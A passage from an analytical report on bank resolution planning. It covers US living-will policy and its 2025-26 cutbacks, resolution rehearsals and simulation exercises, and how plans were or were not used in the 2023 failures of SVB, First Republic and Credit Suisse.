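He is less convincing when he says that the agencies failed the 2015 plans against expectations they had never publicly stated. The agencies had written to the banks in August 2014 and February 2015, asking for simpler legal structures, estimates of capital and liquidity needs, and triggers for a bankruptcy filing. The banks therefore knew what the agencies would assess, but not what standard they had to meet. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in the same month as the rejections and wrote in the title of its report that regulators "could improve transparency and timeliness".

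Gould also objects to the guidance's effect on daily business. It called for groups to build legal entity rationalization into how they create and manage companies. He believes that structures designed for failure can make a bank less efficient at serving customers, though he does not quantify the loss. Gould (2026) abstained when the FDIC's board voted on the favourable letters in May 2026, calling the process "extralegal". He complained that the agencies had moved from asking for plans to asking for the capabilities to carry them out, and then for assurance that the capabilities worked.

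Defenders of the process regard structural change as its purpose. The agencies' 2016 report says the process works by making banks consider resolvability in their everyday decisions about structure, capital and new business. In *Determinations and Feedback on Resolution Plans*, Gruenberg (2016) described the aim as making banks demonstrate that they could fail in an orderly way at no cost to taxpayers. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform wanted regulators to go further, and called the rejections another argument for aggressive action on too-big-to-fail banks (AFR, 2016).

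The statute supports the defenders' view of what living wills are for. Congress let the agencies limit a bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses, which would make little sense if living wills were only meant to describe the bank as it was. But Congress attached conditions to those powers, including a joint finding by the agencies and a chance for the bank to submit a revised plan. Guidance lets regulators obtain much the same changes without meeting those conditions.

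GlobalCapital, a trade publication, made a related criticism after the 2014 letters in *What a way to make a living (will)*. It supported simpler structures and limits on ending derivatives contracts, but asked why regulators should pursue them through plans for a failure whose cause no bank can predict. Ordinary rules work well for requirements that apply to every large bank, as they did for long-term debt, but less well for problems specific to one bank. To learn that JPMorgan's strategy depended on its subsidiaries' credit ratings, a regulator had to read the bank's plan and ask questions.

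The agencies could meet most of Gould's legal objection by putting the common requirements into a rule, after consultation, and using letters only for problems specific to one bank. Gould himself suggests making a rule of any guidance that is binding in practice, although he would prefer to drop much of the guidance. His proposal that banks file only every five to ten years looks harder to defend. The eight largest groups now file every two years, and it still took several rounds of review to find and fix Citigroup's data problems. That would have taken decades if the filings were ten years apart.

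### The cutback in 2025 and 2026

The US began loosening the rules before Gould took office. In 2019 the agencies exempted nearly all domestic holding companies with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets from the living-will requirement in section 165(d). Gruenberg voted against the proposal, and *Statement by Martin J. Gruenberg* argues that it significantly underestimated the risks of a failure at that size. Since the exemption, the separate plans that the FDIC requires from insured banks have been the main living wills for most US banks in that range.

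The FDIC is now cutting back those plans. It began in 2025 by waiving some requirements, including the failure scenario. In June 2026 it proposed deletions, several of which concern structure. A bank must currently identify parts of its business that a buyer could take over separately, and explain what might make that difficult. It must also analyse the obstacles to separating from its parent company. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the proposal would replace this analysis with a description of how the bank relies on its affiliates in its daily operations, with no need to identify obstacles.

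The FDIC would also stop judging whether a plan is credible and check only that the bank had supplied the required information. The rule would lose its specific enforcement provisions, and banks would no longer publish any part of their filings.

In their place the FDIC has proposed lower deposit insurance premiums for large banks that can quickly fill an online data room for potential buyers, or give the FDIC direct access to their systems. That may well improve the sale of a failed bank, since bidders need data within hours, but it gives the bank no reason to reorganise itself. The invented group could qualify with an accurate data room and still have its mortgage loans, staff and software licence in three different companies.

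Both changes were still proposals in July 2026, but the FDIC had already excused all the covered banks from filing in 2027. Gould voted for the proposals as a first step and asked for further cuts (*Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, 2026). The OCC finished its own cutback by ending its recovery planning guidelines on 1 May. The duty in section 165(d) remains because only Congress can repeal it, and in May Gould complained that the agencies had yet to start reforming the plans it requires.

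The UK is also reducing the burden but will keep publishing its verdicts. According to Credit Connect's *Bank of England streamlines reporting and disclosure requirements* (2026), regulators completed a package of lighter reporting rules in March. They had consulted on raising the threshold for a full assessment from £50 billion of retail deposits to £100 billion. Smith expects the fourth assessment no earlier than 2029-30.

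British regulators are also relying more heavily on the results. Smith's letter says credible resolution arrangements have allowed the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to lower its benchmark for how much capital the banking system needs. If the verdicts are too generous, a failing bank could be harder to resolve than expected and have less capital to absorb its losses.

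## What do rehearsals reveal that written plans do not?

A bank's plan might have the treasurer pledge $5 billion of bonds to the central bank within a day, but a regulator can't tell from the plan whether the computer system will accept the bonds, or whether anyone else can sign if the treasurer is away. Banks and authorities look for such faults with a dry run, a rehearsal of all or part of a recovery or resolution plan.

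Many of the faults that rehearsals reveal are in the order of the work. In an invented example, an authority's procedure allows 20 hours between a bank's failure and the decision on how to resolve it. The valuers need 10 hours, the lawyers 6 and the team drafting the decision 8. In the written plan, the valuers and lawyers work at the same time, so the decision takes 18 hours. Each team has described its own part correctly, but in a rehearsal the lawyers explain that they can't start without the valuation, which raises the total to 24 hours, 4 more than the procedure allows.

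### Sixteen banking groups

EU rules require banks to test their preparations for resolution but don't mention dry runs of recovery plans. The EBA's *Report on Recovery Plans Dry Runs* (2026) compares the recovery plans that 16 cross-border banking groups from 10 EU countries submitted in the second half of 2024. Two-thirds of the groups had held a dry run at some point. The sample consisted of whichever plans were available, so it may not represent Europe's banks as a whole.

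Banks most often tested whether they could carry out their recovery options, usually the ones that raise cash. They practised pledging collateral, issuing debt and selling assets, and some used their real IT platform in a test environment. Many also tested escalation by simulating the breach of a recovery indicator and having committees decide what to do. Fewer tested their communications or whether they could produce the information they would need.

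Supervisors had asked banks to test their options for raising liquidity, and the bank runs of spring 2023 made the subject urgent. However, ECB supervisors already had fewer doubts about these options than about sales of subsidiaries. A bank can't rehearse such a sale without a buyer, but it can practise assembling the accounts and contracts a buyer would want to see.

No banking group tested its whole plan in one exercise. The EBA recommends testing the parts over several years. In its example, a bank practises selling assets in the first year, practises crisis decisions and communication in the second, and runs a full-scale exercise at a subsidiary in the third. Only the full-scale exercise would show how the parts work together, and it would cover just that subsidiary.

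Most of the banks that held dry runs reported learning something. They changed the steps for involving senior managers after a breach, or added preparatory work to an option. Some concluded that they should have simulated their dealings with the supervisor, especially for the slower and more complex options. A few banks raised or lowered their rating of how feasible an option was.

Other exercises produced no lessons. The EBA found that these often had no clear purpose beyond satisfying a supervisor, and ended with a good result and no follow-up. In the more useful ones, the bank set its objectives beforehand, reported the faults to senior managers and gave someone a deadline for fixing each one. But the EBA relied on the banks' own accounts, so it may have mistaken some well-documented exercises for good ones. A lowered rating is more convincing evidence, because a bank has little to gain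 from marking down its own plan.

### A two-hour exercise

The EBA's *Handbook on SimEx* (2025), a guide to simulation exercises for resolution authorities, includes a worked example in an annex. In the example, an authority has written a new procedure for deciding what to do with a failing bank but has never used it. Three of its staff invent a bank, Mock Continental Capital, with €12 billion of assets and €1 billion of equity. They tell the participants about the exercise two weeks ahead and send them the rules and documents a week ahead.

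The exercise starts when the organisers announce that the bank is failing. A mock valuation puts its remaining equity at €0.1 billion. Each participant in turn says whether this is the information they expected, what they would do with it, who they would send the result to and how long it would take in a real case. An auditor notes any departure from the procedure and any decision people must make that the procedure leaves out. After two hours the participants reach a decision and discuss the problems straight away. They then have a week to answer a survey, and the organisers take two more weeks to write a report listing what to fix.

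A session like this would probably reveal that the lawyers were waiting for the valuation. It would reveal little else, because the organisers have assumed that credible buyers exist, that the buyer will cover all the bank's cash needs and that nothing unexpected will happen. The fictional bank has €3 billion of cash and securities against €7 billion of deposits, so it would run out if customers withdrew 43% of their money. The participants must also assume that the bank should go into resolution, and the organisers intervene if they choose liquidation. These limits are reasonable for the first test of a new procedure, but the result would not prove that the authority can resolve a bank.

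Harder exercises include "injects", new information that the organisers introduce partway through. The EBA's *Handbook on Simulation Exercises for Resolution Authorities* (2025) gives examples such as one where a second, worse valuation arrives after the team has started work on the first, and another where every interested buyer drops out after making a non-binding offer.

### Should the participants know?

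Some of the 16 banking groups gave their staff no training beforehand because they wanted the exercise to surprise them, as a crisis would. An unannounced exercise tests who answers the phone, whether the deputies have the right passwords and how long a committee takes to meet. A warning would hide these things, because people who know the date will keep the day free and reread the plan.

The arguments for announcing a drill in advance are mostly practical. The EBA advises organisers to tell everyone early, so that people can set aside the time and suggest improvements. Banks that involved subsidiaries in several countries thought that even short notice made the exercise run better. A surprise drill can also do damage if a trader who doesn't know it is a drill sells real bonds, or if a rumour reaches customers.

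Whether to warn staff about a drill should depend on what the organisers want to measure. A warning spoils a test of response times but does little harm to a check on the order of the steps, because the lawyers will need the valuation however well they have prepared. For short drills, the EBA suggests telling staff that a drill is coming but not exactly when. It also recommends that organisers keep the full design from participants when looking for gaps in a procedure, and that performance in drills not count in staff appraisals.

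### How the authorities practise

The EBA sorts the authorities' exercises into six kinds, which authorities can combine in an end-to-end simulation. Its estimates of the preparation needed come from authorities that have run these exercises.

| Exercise | What people do | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorm | Experts discuss how they would respond to a failing bank | 1 or 2 people |
| Desktop exercise | Staff talk through a written procedure without carrying it out | 2 to 4 people, 2 to 6 weeks |
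| Walkthrough | Staff carry out the procedure with mock data, more slowly than in reality | No estimate |
| Fire drill | Staff practise one task, such as opening a data room | No estimate |
| Decision-making exercise | Managers weigh the options and choose | 2 to 6 people, 2 to 4 months |
| Operational simulation | Staff carry out a plan as if the event were real, but take no decisions | 2 to 6 people, 2 to 4 months |
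| End-to-end simulation | Several authorities manage most or all of a simulated failure | 5 to 15 people, 6 to 12 months |

Desktop exercises can show an authority that its procedures are logical, but not that its staff can carry them out in time. Authorities can't hold end-to-end simulations often because of their cost. The EBA is preparing for a new mandate to coordinate EU-wide simulations that involve both supervisors and resolution authorities (EBA, 2026).

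The most senior exercises bring together the heads of the US, UK and EU authorities, central banks and finance ministries. The FDIC hosted one in Washington on 18 April 2026 to help participants better understand each other's rules and coordinate if a global bank fails. The series goes back to 2014, and authorities from the euro area's banking union joined in 2016, according to a Single Resolution Board announcement (SRB, 2022).

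These meetings probably help, since officials who have met are more likely to trust each other in a crisis. But the April meeting coincided with the spring meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which many such officials attend anyway, so it did not test how quickly they could assemble. The announcements by the FDIC and in SRB (2026) also give no details of the scenario, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the exercise was.

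### Filling a data room in 48 hours

Bidders for a failed bank study its loans, deposits and contracts in a virtual data room, a secure website for documents. Hill (2025), in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, said nearly all the institutions the FDIC had consulted about bidding stressed the value of complete and timely data rooms. Bidders who can't see what they are buying offer less, and the FDIC's insurance fund pays the difference.

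Hill wants to rely less on "static plans" and more on tests of what banks can do. His example is the list of key employees that a bank includes in its plan. The list may be out of date when the bank fails, so the bank needs to be able to produce an accurate one that day.

The FDIC planned to test in 2026 how quickly large banks that filed full plans in 2025 or 2026 could fill a data room, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026). Under the FDIC's June proposals, a voluntary test would replace the compulsory ones. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), a bank would get at least four weeks' notice and then have 48 hours to supply everything on a specified list. It would get no credit for a partial result and would repeat the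 test every three years.

A bank that passed would pay 0.5 basis points (0.005%) less for deposit insurance, charged on roughly its assets minus its equity. The invented bank, with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of equity, would save $4.6 million a year. Hill justified the discount by saying that banks that opt in "are expected to cost the FDIC less upon failure", according to S&P Global. That is plausible, but the FDIC has no record of such failures to base it on.

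The terms make the test easier than a real failure. If the FDIC closed a bank at 6 p.m. on Friday and the bank took the full 48 hours, bidders would see the last documents at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 14 hours before the branches opened at 8 a.m. on Monday. To be sold over a weekend, the bank would have to start filling the data room before it failed, while its managers were still trying to save it. With four weeks' notice, a bank could also assemble most of the files before the 48 hours began. The FDIC could reduce that problem by asking for figures dated on the first day of the test.

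The Financial Services Forum objects that the largest banks already have data rooms for their living wills, which should satisfy the test in full. That would be reasonable if the FDIC had recently timed those banks supplying the same information. Otherwise the banks would get credit for a capability that nobody had checked.

The proposal would also reduce what the FDIC learns from other rehearsals. Cleary Gottlieb points out that banks would no longer have to describe the results of exercises they run themselves. The FDIC would know whether a bank had passed the data-room test, but might never hear about a failed attempt to separate its payroll system from its parent's. The proposal was probably still pending in late November 2026, since *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) listed no final rule.

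### Panic, closed markets and politics

In an exercise, the organisers play the people who cause most of the trouble in a real failure. They script the fictional buyers' replies, so the authority practises comparing two bids but doesn't learn whether anyone would bid. They can also simulate a closed market, but the exercise won't show which markets would close or for how long.

Panic is hard to reproduce in a rehearsal because participants know the money isn't real and the organisers can stop the exercise, and because depositors aren't there. The nearest substitute is time pressure, but the results so far aren't encouraging. The EBA reports that when exercises run on accelerated time, meetings between different authorities tend to last disproportionately long. The accelerated time may be the only cause, which authorities could check by holding one such meeting at real speed.

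Political choices may be the least realistic part of an exercise. A finance minister who agrees to a bail-in during a rehearsal loses nothing. In a real crisis, the bondholders may include the country's pension funds, and a colleague may be asking for a bailout. Exercises can prepare ministers by showing them the choice in advance, but their decisions there are weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis.

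Nobody appears to have compared how rehearsed and unrehearsed banks performed in a real crisis. The EBA calls dry runs "extremely useful and effective", but it relies mainly on the opinions of the banks that hold them. A comparison would be difficult because few large banks fail, and banks that rehearse carefully are probably better managed in other ways.

The FDIC's record gives some indirect evidence that rehearsals can expose weaknesses that written plans miss. Hill said that the agency's computer model for finding the cheapest way to resolve a bank often took staff days to run, and that the failures of 2023 showed the need for a faster one. The new model takes hours. A timed drill before 2023 could have exposed the old model's slowness. Three years after those failures, the FDIC's inspector general still listed readiness to carry out resolutions among the agency's eight top challenges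 (FDIC OIG, 2026).

Years of cross-border exercises also failed to resolve a legal problem. US law generally requires companies to register new securities, including shares issued in a bail-in, unless an exemption applies. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in 2023, staff at the US securities regulator warned that a bail-in of bonds held by American investors would face legal challenges, according to Hill. Switzerland was not part of the US, UK and EU exercises, but the same question could arise for a British bank with American bondholders. The participants may have missed the problem, or found it without solving it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board was setting up a task force, chaired by the FDIC, to work on it.

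## Were the plans used when large banks failed in 2023?

Between 10 March and 1 May 2023, three US banks failed, each with more than $100 billion of assets. During that period the Swiss government also arranged the emergency sale of Credit Suisse, one of the 30 banks that regulators ranked as most important to the world's financial system. The FDIC had received living wills from two of the three US banks but had not finished reviewing them. Swiss authorities had a resolution ready for Credit Suisse and chose not to use it.

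### Silicon Valley Bank, Wednesday to Monday

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. By the end of 2022, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

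SVB put much of this money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such a fall if it intends to hold the bond until it matures. SVB's capital therefore looked sound even though it had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses, nearly as much as its $15.5 billion of equity.

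On 8 March the bank tried to repair its finances by selling other bonds and raising capital. Any recovery plan would list both steps as options, but announcing them started the run.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March, after the stock market closed | SVB announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise about $2 billion of capital |
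| Thursday 9 March | Its share price fell 60%, customers withdrew about $42 billion, and the FDIC learned that the bank might fail |
| Thursday, close of business | The bank's cash balance was about minus $958 million, according to California's bank regulator |
| Friday 10 March, morning | Customers had asked for another $100 billion. California closed the bank and the FDIC took over |
| Sunday 12 March, evening | The US government announced that it would protect every depositor at SVB, and at Signature Bank in New York, which the state had closed that day |
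| Monday 13 March | A bridge bank opened with all of SVB's deposits |

SVB's customers withdrew or tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days, about 85% of its deposits. In the earlier example of an invented bank, the liquidity coverage ratio was calculated as if 40% of uninsured company deposits would leave in 30 days. SVB's customers were unusually quick because they shared investors and kept accounts at other banks, and SVB set no daily limit on withdrawals.

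SVB could have borrowed from the Federal Reserve against its bonds, but it had not tested this in 2022 and had neither the collateral nor the paperwork in place, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). A test would probably have exposed the problem. No US rule required SVB to write a recovery plan, because the OCC's guidelines covered national banks and SVB had a state charter. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

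### The plan SVB had filed

SVB sent the FDIC its first resolution plan in December 2022. A review takes about four months, but the bank failed three months after submitting it. The FDIC division that sells and winds down failed banks did not get access to the plan until 9 March, the day before the closure, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024).

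Earlier access to SVB's plan would not have helped much, because it named no potential buyers for the bank or its parts and left out the bank's liquidity needs and how it would communicate in a crisis. SVB might have had a better plan if the FDIC had not suspended the requirement in November 2018 while it reconsidered the rules. The inspector general estimates that without the pause, SVB would have filed its first plan in 2019 and Signature in 2021. Signature had filed nothing when it failed, because its first plan was not due until June 2023.

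The FDIC had also prepared for a much slower failure. Its framework for large regional banks, written in August 2022, assumed about 18 months between the first concern and the closure.

| | On the watch list | Heightened monitoring | Final preparations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC's expected timeline | 270 days | 180 days | 90 days |
| SVB | 323 days | None | 1 day |
| Signature | 345 days | None | 2 days |
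| First Republic | None | 48 days | 4 days |

The inspector general concluded that the FDIC's readiness was "not sufficiently mature". Its written procedures still had 35 high-priority gaps, including in the steps for letting bidders examine a failed bank. The branch that prepares for large failures had 28 vacancies in 97 positions. Some staff did not know who was in charge. The staff who sold the banks did not know the new framework, so they mostly used procedures designed for smaller banks.

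Other preparations, which the FDIC could make without knowing which bank would fail, worked. Its agreed templates for setting up a bridge bank let it open two within days, and its executive search programme quickly found chief executives for both. It also gave thousands of employees custom-designed retention packages.

### The weekend decision to protect all depositors

On Friday the FDIC chose the cheapest method, as the law normally requires. It moved the insured deposits to a temporary bank and told uninsured depositors that they would receive part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. SVB's customers were mostly companies, and many needed their deposits to pay staff.

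The uninsured depositors would probably have recovered most of their money. An early FDIC estimate put the cost of protecting them at $14.2 billion, and Wilmarth cites a later estimate of $19.2 billion. If customers had already withdrawn $42 billion of uninsured money, about $114 billion remained, so the loss would have been roughly 12 to 17 cents on the dollar. The range is uncertain because the FDIC made its estimates after a rescue that helped preserve the bank's value. On Saturday, nobody could tell depositors at other banks how large the loss would be, and many were already moving their money.

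The FDIC looked for a buyer over the weekend but received no bid it could accept. On Sunday the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended the exception for risks to the whole financial system, and the Treasury Secretary approved it. This let the FDIC protect all deposits, and it recovered the cost through a special levy on other banks. Shareholders lost everything, and other unsecured creditors took losses.

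The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against their bonds at face value. A bank with the $80 bond in the earlier example could borrow $100 against it, so it no longer had to sell it at a loss to repay depositors. No bank could have relied on this programme in its living will, because the programme did not exist until that Sunday.

Wilmarth argues that the FDIC should also have used Title II to take over SVB's parent company. Instead, the parent went into an ordinary bankruptcy that its creditors controlled, and claimed $1.9 billion it had deposited at the bank. Title II would have blocked that claim and let the FDIC sell the group's securities and venture capital businesses. This could plausibly have saved money, but the FDIC would have been using an untried procedure in the middle of a panic.

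### First Republic

First Republic, a San Francisco bank for wealthy customers, had about $230 billion of assets. Depositors began to leave on 10 March, and the bank lasted another seven weeks. It had filed its third resolution plan in December 2022, and the FDIC staff who would later sell the bank had seen it. On 1 May California's bank regulator closed First Republic, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day without using the systemic risk exception.

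The sale still cost the FDIC an estimated $13 billion, about 6% of the bank's assets, compared with $16.1 billion, about 8%, at SVB (FDIC estimate, May 2023). The failure was expensive even with a more mature plan and seven weeks of notice, probably because most of the loss came from loans and bonds that had already lost value. The FDIC prepared using its own planning document because its new template for large banks was still a prototype after two years.

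### Credit Suisse and the resolution it never entered

The Swiss authorities had much more time. Credit Suisse had suffered years of losses and scandals, and in October 2022 rumours about its solvency led customers to withdraw up to CHF 15 billion a day. The bank held CHF 230 billion of easily sold assets and had reported a liquidity coverage ratio of 180% in September, so it survived without borrowing from the central bank.

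The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, is also the resolution authority. From the summer of 2022 it worked with the authorities of the countries where Credit Suisse did most of its business to prepare a bail-in through a single point of entry. FINMA valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order and cut the time it needed to carry out a resolution to five days. Authorities abroad confirmed they would support the resolution.

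In March 2023 Credit Suisse delayed its annual report. In the week after SVB failed, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder publicly ruled out investing more. On 15 March the bank asked the Swiss National Bank for emergency loans. By Sunday 19 March FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash, although its capital still met the legal requirements.

That weekend the authorities could have carried out the bail-in. It would have turned more than CHF 50 billion of capital instruments and debt into new equity, and the bank would have reopened on Monday with a CET1 ratio of about 44%. The average for large euro-area banks in 2025 was about 16%. Instead, the government backed a sale to UBS, the other big Swiss bank.

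| | Prepared resolution | Sale to UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds | Lose everything | Lost everything, about CHF 16 billion |
| Holders of other loss-absorbing bonds | Become the new owners | Kept their bonds, which UBS took over |
| Government's exposure | Guarantee on central bank loans of up to CHF 100 billion | The same guarantee, plus up to CHF 9 billion of losses after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion |
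| Emergency law | Needed for the guaranteed loans | Needed for the loans and to remove both banks' shareholder votes |

The authorities doubted that more capital would bring customers back. They feared that a bail-in, days after several US failures, would spread losses and panic among investors around the world. A sale gave customers a strong new owner on Monday morning. The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that winding up a global bank under the official plan was legally possible but that "the economic damage would be considerable".

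Others thought the danger was smaller. In July 2023 the Financial Stability Board's reviewers interviewed 13 large global investors, most of whom had expected a resolution and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank. An expert group appointed by the Swiss government reported that most people it had interviewed rated the risk of a global crisis much lower than the authorities had. But these people were judging the risk after the rescue had succeeded, and they would not have been held responsible for a panic.

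The sale ended the run. Credit Suisse repaid the guaranteed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee against losses in August, so taxpayers lost nothing.

### The bond write-down, the courts and the inquiry

The riskiest bonds were additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, the type of contingent convertible bond that counts towards a bank's capital. Their holders lost everything, while shareholders, who normally bear losses first, were paid CHF 3 billion. FINMA relied on the emergency law and on a contract term that allowed a write-down if the bank received extraordinary public support. Authorities in the UK, the EU and Hong Kong quickly reassured investors that shareholders would bear losses first in their jurisdictions.

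In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA's order was unlawful. It found that the contract's conditions had not been met, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital, and that the emergency law was not a valid basis for taking the bondholders' property. The court did not order anyone to restore the bonds, and FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

The same bondholders would also have lost everything in the prepared bail-in, but only after shareholders had, and FINMA would have been using its ordinary statutory powers. The authorities avoided the uncertainty of a bail-in in March 2023 but took on years of litigation over the alternative they chose. That may still have been the right choice, because litigation does less damage than a bank run.

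In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed the collapse on years of mismanagement at Credit Suisse and accepted that the authorities had helped prevent a global financial crisis. It criticised FINMA for granting the bank generous relief from capital rules in 2017. It also criticised the government for being slow to create a permanent scheme for lending to a bank in resolution, without which even the prepared resolution needed emergency legislation.

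### Two failures that ended in resolution

Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest bank, ran out of cash in June 2017 after a run on its deposits. The Single Resolution Board wrote off or converted its shares and riskier bonds, about €4 billion in all, and sold the bank to Santander overnight for €1. Branches opened the next morning, depositors lost nothing and the sale needed no public money. The EU's General Court dismissed the first investor challenges in 2022.

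The Board did not follow its plan for Banco Popular either. The plan was for a bail-in, which would not have brought in cash quickly enough, so the Board used a different power and sold the bank.

SVB's British subsidiary was much smaller, with £11.6 billion of assets. On 10 March 2023 it lost about 30% of its deposits in five or six hours. The Bank of England's plan was to put it into insolvency, because the UK financial system didn't depend on any of its services. That evening the Bank announced that it would do so unless something changed. The announcement attracted buyers, and by Monday the Bank had used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, writing off the capital instruments that the US parent held. The UK government also exempted HSBC from part of the rules that separate retail from investment banking.

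In both cases the authorities could legally transfer the bank without its shareholders' consent, and they had a buyer large enough to absorb it. The buyers mattered at least as much as the legal powers. After buying Banco Popular, Santander raised about €7 billion of new capital, which Banco Popular could not have raised by itself.

### Did the planning help?

Gould (2026) points out that neither SVB nor Credit Suisse followed its plan. He doubts that anyone at SVB or the FDIC had planned to pay out only insured deposits on Friday and then protect all depositors on Sunday. He describes living wills as a compliance exercise that produces documents too long for managers or officials to consult in a crisis, and notes that they did not prevent large losses to the FDIC's insurance fund.

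He is right about the outcomes, but SVB is weak evidence that plans are useless. It had filed one incomplete plan, three months before it failed, and hardly anyone who needed the plan had read it. Credit Suisse is stronger evidence, because the authorities had a well-prepared plan and still preferred a different solution.

Gould also relies on Ohlrogge (2025), *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?*, for the claim that the FDIC has become worse at resolving banks. Ohlrogge attributes only $4 billion of the estimated $45 billion in extra costs over fifteen years to money that went to uninsured depositors. Gould reports that Ohlrogge attributes the other $41 billion to new inefficiencies in the resolution process. In an earlier summary, Ohlrogge (2023) found that uninsured depositors lost money in only 6% of US bank failures over those years, although such losses were normal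 before 2008.

The dates do not support Gould's suspicion that living wills contributed to the decline. Costs began rising in 2008, about four years before large banks first filed plans with the FDIC, and SVB and First Republic are the only banks that filed such plans and then failed. Ohlrogge's estimate better supports Gould's other argument, that the FDIC should put more effort into its own auctions. If most of the extra cost comes from the sale process, a longer plan from the bank will not remove it.

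Edgens of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, makes a similar case in *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork*. She likens the FDIC's response to improving fire safety with stricter building codes while ignoring how quickly the fire brigade arrives. She also suggests that the FDIC had not finished reviewing the plans partly because it asked for too much information. The inspector general instead blamed the suspension of filings and a shortage of staff, and SVB's plan lacked the facts needed to sell the bank.

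The Financial Stability Board, by contrast, concluded from the Credit Suisse case that the international framework was sound because it gave the Swiss "an executable alternative" to the sale. Years of work on the bank's legal structure, valuations and service contracts had made a resolution possible within days. FINMA said it would have gone ahead with the bail-in if the merger talks had failed.

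That alternative probably also helped the sale, because Credit Suisse's directors had to choose between CHF 3 billion for their shareholders and a resolution in which shareholders would get nothing. If so, a plan can be useful even if nobody carries it out. But the Board was reviewing its own standard, in consultation with the authorities that had handled the failures, and nobody has yet shown that customers would stay with a global bank after a bail-in.

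The Board also judged the FDIC more favorably than the inspector general did, crediting it with useful exercises and clearly defined roles. The inspector general found too few exercises and confusion about who was in charge. The inspector general's account is more convincing because it was based on access to the FDIC's internal documents and staff and came more than a year later. Both agreed that the bridge banks opened quickly.

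Banks may benefit from planning even if they never fail. *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*, by the consultancy Patomak Global Partners, credits planning with better data, simpler legal structures and stronger arrangements for keeping services running. Patomak advises banks on regulation, so it has an interest in the work continuing, but its list matches what FINMA found useful at Credit Suisse. The most useful results of planning in 2023 were capabilities, such as fast valuations and ready-made bridge banks, and the least useful was the choice of strategy.

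### Why authorities set the plans aside

The speed of the failures explains much of what happened in the US. The FDIC had one day's notice, so it had no time to market SVB before the bank closed, and staff reading the plan for the first time could not have checked it. At Credit Suisse, FINMA had about nine months and finished its preparations, so speed does not explain what happened there.

The planners had also prepared for the wrong kind of failure. A bail-in repairs a bank that has lost its capital, but Credit Suisse and Banco Popular ran out of cash because customers had stopped trusting them. SVB had lost both capital and trust. The Financial Stability Board concluded that new capital is not enough if a bank cannot also borrow, and that authorities should prepare to combine methods. At Credit Suisse, for example, FINMA could have written off the shares and some debt and then sold the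 bank to UBS. FINMA had never planned such a sale because it thought the bank was too large and complex.

Plans also tend to treat a failure as one bank's problem. Zhang (2026) argues that the US regime under the Dodd-Frank Act was designed for a single institution in distress and offers no assurance to the whole system during a panic. The 2023 cases fit that criticism. SVB's own depositors could have waited a week for part of their money, with some hardship, but the authorities were mainly worried about depositors at other banks, whom no plan written by SVB could have calmed.

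Officials were also afraid of using a procedure for the first time. A bail-in of Credit Suisse would have been the first at a global bank, and Title II has never been used. A minister can defend a merger by pointing to earlier ones, but would take the blame for a bail-in that went wrong. Each time authorities avoid these procedures, the next minister faces the same lack of precedent.

### What has changed since 2023

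In the US, the FDIC agreed to all eleven of its inspector general's recommendations and planned to carry them out by 30 June 2026. They included training key staff, tracking lessons from past failures and regularly involving the people who sell banks in reviewing plans. The division responsible for large failures was 55 staff below its authorised level at the end of 2022 and 84 below at the end of 2023. Further cuts began in 2025, and the inspector general warned that they may have left the agency less able to resolve failed banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*.

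In August 2023, US regulators also proposed requiring banks with at least $100 billion of assets to issue long-term debt that could absorb losses before uninsured depositors did. They had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, the FDIC has been cutting what banks must put in their plans. Its 2025 waivers focus the plans on the information it needs to sell a bank over a weekend or run it briefly while looking for a buyer, as CLS Blue Sky Blog explains. The FDIC faced those situations in 2023, so the narrower focus is sensible, but it will help less if no buyer appears. The Federal Reserve has since hired outside reviewers to examine SVB's failure again, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Orders Review of 2023 SVB Collapse*.

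The EU reform that the European Commission proposed in April 2023, most of which applies from 2028, makes it easier to put small and medium-sized banks through resolution. Under certain conditions, deposit insurance funds can help pay to transfer a failed bank's deposits to a buyer. This makes a sale like Banco Popular's possible for banks with too little debt to absorb their losses.

The Financial Stability Board (2023) said it would examine whether governments' arrangements for lending to failed banks were large enough for the range of possible failures. Switzerland's government sent parliament a bill in September 2023 to make its emergency lending scheme permanent. In June 2025 the government also proposed that UBS's parent bank hold enough capital to cover the full value of its foreign subsidiaries. The government estimated that this would require about $26 billion in additional capital.

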